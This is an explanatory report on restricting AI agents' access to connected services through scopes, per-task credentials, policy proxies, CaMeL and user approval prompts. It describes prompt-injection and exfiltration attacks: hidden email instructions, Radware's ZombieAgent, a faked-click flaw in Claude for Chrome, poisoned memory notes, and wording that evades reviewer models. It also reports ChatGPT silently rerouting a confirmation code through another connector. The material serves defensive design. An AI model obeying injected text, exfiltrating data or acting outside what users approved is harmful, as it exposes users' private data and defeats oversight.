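In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them, depending on the simulated user's habits. When a language model played the user, it had to confirm about a quarter as often as with a separate permission for each method. Much of this reduction comes from looser control, since one approval covers every method in the scope. No real people took part, so we don't know how carefully users would read the confirmation requests.

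*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested limited tokens against planted instructions, using five small models that ran locally. Hagverdiyev gave each model a task and some text containing a malicious instruction, and recorded its next request. He then submitted that request with a broad token and with tokens limited to the task. With the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of the models' valid decisions ended in a harmful action, compared with none with the limited tokens.

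The zero result for harmful actions follows almost directly from the test's design, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the task's permissions, and he supplied those permissions himself instead of having a program infer them. The finding that the limited tokens never blocked a permitted request is more informative. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of attempts, but the test didn't check whether they finished the user's task correctly.

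### Excess permissions in real connectors

Zhu and colleagues also applied their solver to the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025. The table gives the number of methods allowed by the scopes each connector requested, and by the smallest set of scopes that would have supported its tools:

| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, needed | Claude, requested | Claude, needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
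| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive (labeled "Google Storage") | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | not tested | not tested |

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT advertised read-only tools for Gmail and Google Calendar but requested permission to change and delete messages and events. ChatGPT's Google apps can now write as well as read, so they may need some of the permissions that were previously excessive.

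### Connectors that change after approval

*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a study by PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, shows how often this kind of growth happens. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37%) changed. Antipov (2026) reported the study in July in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, with a headline stating that a third of connectors had changed their permissions.

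PromptArmor's definition of a change covers more than new permissions. It also includes new tools, rewritten tool descriptions, different inputs and new network addresses. PromptArmor counted 1,686 new tools and 1,127 rewritten descriptions, but only 86 new OAuth scopes, 57 of them from Slack, Brex and Dropbox. If it counted each connector's new scopes separately, at most 32 connectors gained a scope, which is a little over 1% of the sample.

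The new tools may matter more than the new scopes. Refreshing a token can't widen its scopes, so a connector that needs a new scope normally has to send the user back to the consent screen, but it can add a tool without doing so if the existing token already covers it. In the study, 21 read-only connectors gained tools that create, edit or delete content. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. The number of tools that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked as destructive rose from 0 to 4.

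A connector can also start out with far more tools than a user needs. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) report that GitHub's official MCP server had over 90 tools, including some that delete files and logs. They add that almost all agent software enables a server's new tools automatically. All three work for companies that sell security or compliance products, but GitHub's maintainers also saw a problem.

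The GitHub MCP server enabled every tool by default until its maintainers reduced the default to the five most-used groups of tools (tonytrg, *Improving GitHub MCP Server Performance and Resource Consumption*). GitHub (2025) announced this change in October. By December, users of the remote server could enable GitHub tools individually. GitHub (2026) announced filtering by OAuth scope, which presumably hides tools that the user's token can't use.

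The best recent count is 80 tools, listed in June 2026 by an unofficial directory, Claude Marketplaces' *github/github-mcp-server*. GitHub has merged several tools (`issue_write` now both creates and updates issues, for example), so the drop from 90 doesn't show that the server can do less.

Hiding a tool leaves the token unchanged, so it limits the agent but not a thief who has copied the token.

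### Permission for one operation

A scope can allow transfers, but it can't specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that adding more scopes won't solve this because there are too many possible amounts and recipients.

*Rich authorization requests*, an extension to OAuth, let a program request permission for particular values, but the program has to know those values when it makes the request. In the invoice example, the assistant could request permission to create one event on 30 October only after reading the due date, and access to a single message only after finding it. Google would also have to define and check these permissions.

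Sharma and colleagues instead propose PAuth, in which each service works out from the user's own words which calls to expect. In their example, the user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. She signs the text of the task, and Citi and Chase each receive it.
2. Chase has its own language model translate the task into a short program. This model sees no emails or web pages, so hidden text can't reach it.
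3. Ordinary code derives a rule from the program. Chase should expect a transfer to the Citi account for a quarter of the balance, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signature that the agent can't forge.
5. Chase checks the signature, calculates $300 and accepts a transfer of exactly that amount. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

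The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them. It allowed all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls, where "blocked" means that the service asks the user. However, the researchers had first reworded the vaguer tasks. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks also led to a question. The researchers wrote the 634 calls themselves, so the test doesn't show how well PAuth would work against an attacker who tries to exploit a mistake in the translation.

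In the invoice example, Gmail could work out that the assistant should open only messages that its search returned, which would reduce the exposure from 40,000 messages to perhaps a handful. The due date is harder because a language model has to read it from the invoice, and PAuth treats anything a model produces as unpredictable. Google Calendar would therefore ask the user to confirm the event. Asking one question about a specific date seems reasonable for a limit this tight.

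PAuth also reduces privacy, since every service involved sees the full text of the task. If a user asked for help with a medical bill, her bank would see why she is paying it. Each service also has to run a language model, which cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests.

### Credentials for one task

A credential that expires with the task gives a thief less time to use it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes Cloudflare's proposed design, which is built around such credentials. An administrator writes a template for each kind of task, listing the resources the task may use and the actions it may take. When a task starts, the system removes from that list anything the person behind the task isn't allowed to use or do. The agent can't gain access to anything beyond the remaining list during the task. The credential works only with a cryptographic key held by the agent's software,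 and the model sees neither the key nor the credential.

A short lifetime doesn't help much against a fast program. If an intruder can make the assistant fetch 50 messages a second, the assistant could read 30,000 of our user's 40,000 messages in ten minutes, the lifetime in one of Silverlock's examples. The template's limits on data therefore matter more here than the lifetime.

Cloudflare's design also removes permissions during a task, through what Silverlock calls the *Trust Ratchet*. A policy for the invoice could bar the assistant from opening web pages or inviting guests to events once it has fetched a private message. The system gives the message to the model only after every component has applied the new limits. When the model reads the hidden text, the assistant can no longer use those tools to send the bank's messages to the attacker.

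The Trust Ratchet also blocks some legitimate work, because nobody, including the user, can restore a removed permission during the same task. If the user wanted the assistant to compare the invoice's bank details with those on the firm's website, the assistant would have to open the website first or start a new task.

Silverlock presents an architecture but no test results. He also says that nobody yet has a complete solution for an agent that serves several people with different permissions, such as one in a shared work channel. Such an agent might answer Bob with information that only Alice is allowed to see.

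### Which limits need the service to change

| Limit | Who enforces it | What Google would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower existing scope | Google | Nothing |
| MiniScope | A program between the agent and Google | Nothing |
| Rich authorization requests | Google | Define the detailed permissions and check them |
| PAuth | Google or a trusted proxy | Add PAuth's checks, unless a proxy does them |
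| Short-lived credential bound to a key | Whoever receives the credential | Nothing if a proxy receives it, otherwise support for such credentials |
| Agent Access Model | The agent's software and the network | Nothing for the basic design |

An organization that can't wait for Google to offer finer limits can put a proxy in front of Gmail. The proxy holds an ordinary, broad OAuth token and enforces the tighter rules itself. This is probably the quickest option, but it creates another store of valuable tokens, with the risks that the Composio breach exposed.

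### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

One objection to all these designs is that an agent often discovers what it needs while it works. It might learn from the printing firm's email that the invoice is in a shared Drive folder, and a good assistant would look there. A fixed list of permissions would stop it, and a list long enough to cover every such case would hardly restrict the agent.

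When the assistant submits a new plan, MiniScope recalculates the permissions it needs and prompts the user for read access to Drive. This works when the new permission looks out of place. If hidden text in an email makes the assistant plan to delete messages, for example, the user sees an unexpected request for full access to Gmail. It works less well when a malicious plan needs the same permissions as a legitimate one. Permissions also accumulate if the user keeps choosing "Always allow". After a few months, the assistant may have every scope it has ever used, leaving few new requests for the user to review.

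PAuth relies on the assistant to settle a task's details before the user signs it. For example, the assistant might find a file first and then ask the user to approve a task that names it. But the assistant needs some access to find the file, and a task such as "sort out my overdue bills" can't be made exact until most of the work is done. PAuth's tests mainly used tasks whose details could be written down beforehand.

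Cloudflare's model uses earlier runs to suggest changes to a task's permission template. It suggests removing a permission if the task never uses it, and adding one if the same refusal keeps causing failures. This suits a job that runs every night. But an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Silverlock acknowledges both problems and leaves the decision to a reviewer.

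A request that a user makes only once has no such history. Her assistant can start with read-only access to one service, and a proxy can limit the assistant to the messages that match its search. Someone still has to decide whether the shared folder is part of the job, and usually only the user knows.

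## Asking the user before each action

*Per-call consent* means asking the user to approve an individual action before the agent carries it out. The agent can ask when only the user knows whether something, such as a shared folder, is part of the job. Asking can also establish whether she wanted a particular email sent, which Gmail's token check can't do, provided that she reads the prompt and the agent then does exactly what she approved.

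### When ChatGPT asks

Whether ChatGPT asks first depends on the connected account's permission setting and on the action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives examples of actions that may need additional review, including sending a message or an invitation, creating or deleting a file, changing sharing or security settings, spending money, and sharing sensitive personal information. The default setting, "Allow low-risk actions", lets ChatGPT judge which actions are low risk. Adding the printing firm's due date to a calendar creates a record, so ChatGPT might ask first, but the user can't be sure beforehand. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without asking her.

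When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse, approve this one action, or choose a lasting approval. "Allow low-risk actions" approves this action and future low-risk actions with the same connected account. "Always allow" lets ChatGPT take supported future actions without repeated prompts. That wording suggests the approval covers other things the app can do with the account, not just the kind of action on the card.

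OpenAI gives no expiry date for these lasting approvals, but it restricts "Always allow". Members of managed workspaces can't choose it, and neither can anyone whose connection became available automatically. It isn't offered for actions that need additional safety review. Each connected account has its own settings, so a user with two Gmail accounts can have ChatGPT ask before acting on her work mail but not her personal mail.

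OpenAI's *dots*, always-on agents announced on 29 September 2026, use the same app permissions but also have their own rules. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a dot starts with built-in rules about when to ask the user, and users can write custom rules for specific actions.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* reports that purchases through ChatGPT Wallet need approval and biometric verification. Unlike an ordinary prompt, the biometric check would normally stop an intruder who has only a stolen session. But a dot can also make approved purchases with payment methods saved on a shop's own website.

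### When Claude asks

In Claude, owners of company accounts can set each connector tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For example, an owner could let Claude search everyone's mail but block it from sending any. Anthropic says members can't override these settings. Enterprise customers can also set limits for a role, and Claude then applies the stricter of the two settings. Individual users can have Claude ask every time before it uses a given connector tool in chat or in Cowork.

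The length of an approval depends on where the user gives it:

| Where the user approves | Choice | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Allow once | The current action |
| ChatGPT | Allow low-risk actions | This action and later low-risk ones with the same account |
| ChatGPT | Always allow | Supported later actions |
| Claude for Chrome | Allow this action | One action |
| Claude for Chrome | Always allow actions on this site | Later actions on that website |
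| Claude in Slack | Allow | Use of her connectors as the task requires |

In Slack, Claude shows the permission prompt only to the person whose connectors it wants to use. Choosing "Allow" starts what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which Claude asks that person again before posting anything that looks sensitive. They can choose "Allow with review" instead. In Chrome, Claude needs approval for every action on some websites.

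Administrators should test "Needs approval" before relying on it. In *Claude*, a short guide to setting up read-only connectors, Hartherz warns that this setting has the same effect as allowing the tool when Claude runs in auto mode. Anthropic's description of the settings doesn't confirm or contradict this. If Hartherz is right, "Blocked" is the only safe choice for a tool that must never run unattended.

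Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* explains that the company's MCP server doesn't require human confirmation before each call and that it leaves this to the agent's software or a separate policy layer. A user could therefore be asked to confirm a tool call in one assistant but not the same call in another.

### What an approval must be tied to

Suppose the user asks her assistant to send the printing firm's invoice to her accountant, and she approves the email. Her approval should apply to that email only. If the platform records just that she pressed "Allow", something else could happen under the same approval:

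| Detail the approval doesn't cover | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Tool | The assistant uses approval for a draft to send the message |
| Account | The email leaves from her employer's address |
| Arguments | The attachment is a bank statement |
| Recipient | The email goes to a stranger |
| Caller | Another program uses the approval for its own request |
| Time and number of uses | The assistant sends the email again next week |

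Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, give a more formal version of this list. They describe the context of a tool call as

$$\kappa = (A, a, o, x, h)$$

where $A$ is the agent making the call, $a$ the action, $o$ the resource it acts on, $x$ the complete arguments and $h$ any relevant outside facts, such as the time of day. An approval must be tied to every part of the waiting request that the rules depend on. The request also has to wait somewhere the agent can't read or forge the answer, and only an authorized person may give it.

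A platform could do this in four steps:

1. It stores the exact request that the model wrote.
2. It builds the card from the stored request. A summary by the model could leave out the one detail that matters.
3. It records the user's approval against that copy, for one use and a limited time.
4. It sends the stored copy, so the model has no chance to change the recipient after she has approved.

Instructing the assistant to ask first is weaker than enforcing approval outside the model. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot never to send a message unless the user has approved the exact wording and recipients, and to get separate approval for each message. This is the right rule, but if only the model enforces it, hidden text in an email could cause the model to break it.

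Some tools are too broad for a permanent approval to mean much. Apollo's server has a tool called `execute`, which accepts a new query with every call. Most of Apollo's other tools run a query that a developer wrote in advance, and the agent can change only its variables. A user who permanently allows `execute` is approving queries that nobody has written yet, and those queries could change data, depending on the server's configuration.

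The tool may also change after the user approves it, as hundreds of connectors did in PromptArmor's study. For custom MCP servers, ChatGPT keeps the approved description of each tool until an administrator reviews and publishes an update, according to Zuplo's *ChatGPT connectors and apps*. This stops a developer from changing the description without review, but the developer can still change what the server does when it receives the call.

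### A confirmation sent through another connector

*Security* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, is a single user's report that ChatGPT had moved a confirmed action from one connector to another. A developer using the name AldiPower posted the report on 5 November 2026.

A user, AldiPower, had two connectors for the same MCP server enabled in one ChatGPT conversation: a custom connector in developer mode and the published app. Each had its own OAuth client, so the server treated them as two separate programs acting for one user. When AldiPower asked for an action that needed confirmation, the first connector displayed a *widget*, a small interface inside the chat, which issued a one-time confirmation code. ChatGPT then sent that code in a follow-up call through the second connector, without telling AldiPower that it had switched.

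The harm in this setup was probably small, because both connectors led to the same server and the same person's data. Few people other than developers would connect one server twice. But if the second connector had belonged to another company, that company would have received a code meant for someone else. The two connectors could also have had different permissions, so an action the user confirmed under the narrower connection might have been carried out under the broader one.

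The server can protect itself without waiting for OpenAI by recording which client received the code, and for which action and arguments, and refusing the code from any other client. A server that doesn't check which client is calling would accept the code from either connector. With the check, AldiPower's action would have failed even though the user had confirmed it, which is inconvenient but safe. For the confirmation to work reliably, ChatGPT also has to send the follow-up call through the connector that started the process.

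### Approvals the user did not give

A platform also needs to verify that the approval came from the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, which waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

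Manifold Security rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently. With that setting off, the user had a chance to notice. The extension only had to fake a click that Claude accepted as the user's, which it could do without taking over her account.

### Actions that need no approval

Approval prompts protect users only from actions that trigger them. The security company Radware showed in its ZombieAgent research how an attack can avoid them. Hidden instructions in material that ChatGPT read could lead ChatGPT to collect private information from a connected account and send it to an attacker through ordinary web requests. ChatGPT needed no approval for either step, so the user had no chance to refuse. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025.

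Rating each action separately tends to miss this kind of attack, because reading a message and opening a web page each look harmless, and the danger comes from combining them. Millstone and colleagues use the common term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. They argue that a policy should remove or restrict at least one of the three, since the model may not recognize malicious intent.

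Asking the user makes more sense when ChatGPT has read private mail and is about to contact an unfamiliar website than before every read. A user who searches her mail all day would see many prompts if ChatGPT asked each time. The platform would have to track what ChatGPT has read, as Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet does.

OpenAI's dots can look through connected accounts for useful updates before anyone asks, which OpenAI calls *proactive research*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the tools for this can't directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. These limits, which custom rules can't lift, remove the obvious ways for proactive research to send data out.

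The dot can save private notes, though, and it has a browser when it works on an assigned task. If a note contains hidden instructions from a malicious email, the dot might follow them later. OpenAI still applies its usual checks to whatever the dot does with its findings. But users can't currently view or edit individual memories. A user who suspected such a note would have to reset the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks.

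### How carefully people read prompts

In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user complains about confirming every change to a page's properties in Notion, a service for notes and project planning. The user often has ChatGPT update the status, sprint and estimates of planned work, and approves the request every time. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop examining prompts because they have approved so many harmless ones.

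The user asks OpenAI for approvals limited to one kind of action, selected databases, or the next 30 minutes. Any of these would be safer than a permanent approval for the whole account, and they would remove most of the prompts the user finds pointless.

One complaint doesn't establish how most people behave. A high approval rate wouldn't show whether they pay attention either, because nearly all requests are legitimate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a user who judges every prompt correctly still approves 99.9% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse. MiniScope's simulation involved no real users, so it couldn't measure this.

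A simple calculation shows why the number of prompts matters. Suppose a user carefully reads at most $r$ prompts a day, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. If she sees $n$ prompts, and careful reading catches a harmful one with probability $c$, then the chance that she misses a harmful prompt is

$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - c \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{r}{n}\right)$$

The table assumes that she reads ten prompts a day. In the last column, an attacker causes one harmful prompt on each of three days, and she always catches it if she reads it carefully.

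| Prompts per day | Misses one, if reading always works | Misses one, if reading works 80% of the time | Misses at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 50 | 80% | 84% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 92% | 99.9% |

These figures come from the assumptions, not from observing real users. People don't choose what to read at random, and an unexpected request to delete a mailbox would probably get more attention than a tenth request to add a calendar entry. A skilled attacker would avoid such a conspicuous request. If the printing firm's invoice contains false bank details, the user could read the prompt carefully and still approve the payment.

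Going from 50 prompts a day to 20 reduces the chance that a user misses a harmful request from 80% to 50%, but only if that request is still among the 20. If the user reduced the prompts by choosing "Always allow" for the account the attacker wants to use, she may never see the request. The prompts to remove are those for actions that can't do much harm, either inherently or because another control limits them.

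### Rules at the tool boundary

Fixed rules can handle many of these decisions without asking the user. Millstone and colleagues place a program between the agent and the connected service, an approach they call *out-of-band policy enforcement*. Unlike MiniScope, this program also checks the arguments and the data the service returns.

Suppose the user's company puts such a program in front of its mail system:

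1. The program translates the tool call into an agent, an action, a resource and arguments. It learns the agent's identity from the platform, so the agent can't claim to be a different one.
2. Every call starts out as denied. A policy by whoever is responsible for the mail can make it eligible. A second policy for this particular agent can tighten the result but never loosen it.
3. The program permits the call, denies it or defers it. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent and becomes a denial if none arrives in time.
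4. The program can narrow a permitted call before sending it, for instance by limiting how many messages it may return.
5. It then removes forbidden messages or fields from the response before the model sees them.

A company could permit email to colleagues, defer email to new addresses, and deny any email that has a payroll file attached. The user would get a prompt only for new addresses. Her approval would release only the deferred request, so it couldn't override the ban on payroll files.

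The researchers tested a simplified version with four models on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two services for tracking work and support requests. In some tasks, an attacker adapted to the agent's responses. In 3,621 trials, the failure rate fell from 57.6% without the program to 0.2% with it. The researchers counted a failure if protected data reached the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. This definition is broad, so many of the failures without the program may have exposed data only to the model. When each group of related trials counted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 27.7 to 54.9).

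With the rules in place, agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. Presumably some of the unfulfilled requests needed data that the rules withheld. But the share of requests that agents completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points, or 19.1 when a second language model judged the answers. Without the program, agents had often completed requests by using information they weren't supposed to see.

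The program didn't stop every leak. In four final answers, the agent worked out an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed information about the hidden ones. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of this system. They wrote the rules for services they had built themselves. They didn't test human approval, so the results don't show how well people would handle deferred calls.

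Somebody also has to write the rules. A company can pay an administrator to do that, while a person with a personal Gmail account would probably depend on the platform's rules.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from. Like PAuth, it starts by turning the user's request into a program. In the invoice example, it works roughly like this:

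1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the due date, create a calendar event.
2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the date. It has no tools, so hidden text can't make it send anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels the date as coming from the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against these labels.

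A CaMeL policy might let text from an email go into the user's own calendar, but require her approval before the assistant sends a message to an address that came from an email. If she asks the assistant to write to her accountant, no prompt is necessary when she gives the address herself, but CaMeL can prompt her if the address came from an emailed invoice. She sees fewer prompts than if she had to approve every action, and each prompt has a specific reason for concern.

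CaMeL can't verify the due date on the invoice. It also has trouble with tasks like "do whatever the printing firm asks in its email", because the first model can't write the program without reading the email. The program at Redpanda's tool boundary would let the agent continue with such a task and check each call as it was made, so it suits open-ended work better. But the boundary's rules, as described here, cover agents, actions and data, and don't trace each argument to its source.

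### Automatic approval by a second model

A platform can also use a second model to decide whether a call should go ahead. Several products already include automatic checks. OpenAI lists "auto-review" among its controls for persistent agents, and its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) refers to a separate check before a dot acts. A second model can handle requests that no rule covers, but it can also approve a harmful call or block a legitimate one.

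As an invented example, suppose an assistant makes 50 calls a day for 200 days, and 10 of the 10,000 calls are harmful. If the reviewing model stops 90% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones, it stops 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones. If it passes these to the user, she gets roughly one prompt every two days and has time to read each one, but the remaining harmful call goes through without her seeing it.

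If prompted for every call, the user from the earlier table would catch 2 of the 10 harmful calls, or 20%. On these assumptions, the reviewer does better if it stops more than 20% of them. That is a low standard, so I think automatic approval is reasonable for someone who would otherwise click through 50 prompts a day. Someone who gets five prompts a day and reads them all would gain less from it.

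The reviewing model's mistakes aren't independent, however. Two users who stop reading will miss different prompts, but the same model may check calls for millions of people, so an attacker who finds wording that gets past it can reuse that wording on all of them. The 90% in the example could therefore fall quickly once attackers start looking for such wording.

If the reviewer reads the invoice, the hidden text that misled the assistant may mislead the reviewer too. A platform can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer only the user's request and the proposed call. The reviewer would still detect that forwarding bank messages has nothing to do with a calendar entry, but it couldn't check whether the due date matches the invoice.

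Fixed rules should decide whether to allow actions whose harm the platform can define in advance, since hidden text can't change the rules. A reviewer is more useful for the remaining routine calls, including those in overnight tasks. If the reviewer stops one, the platform can hold it until the user wakes up. Delaying a calendar entry does no harm, but an invoice due that morning might go unpaid.
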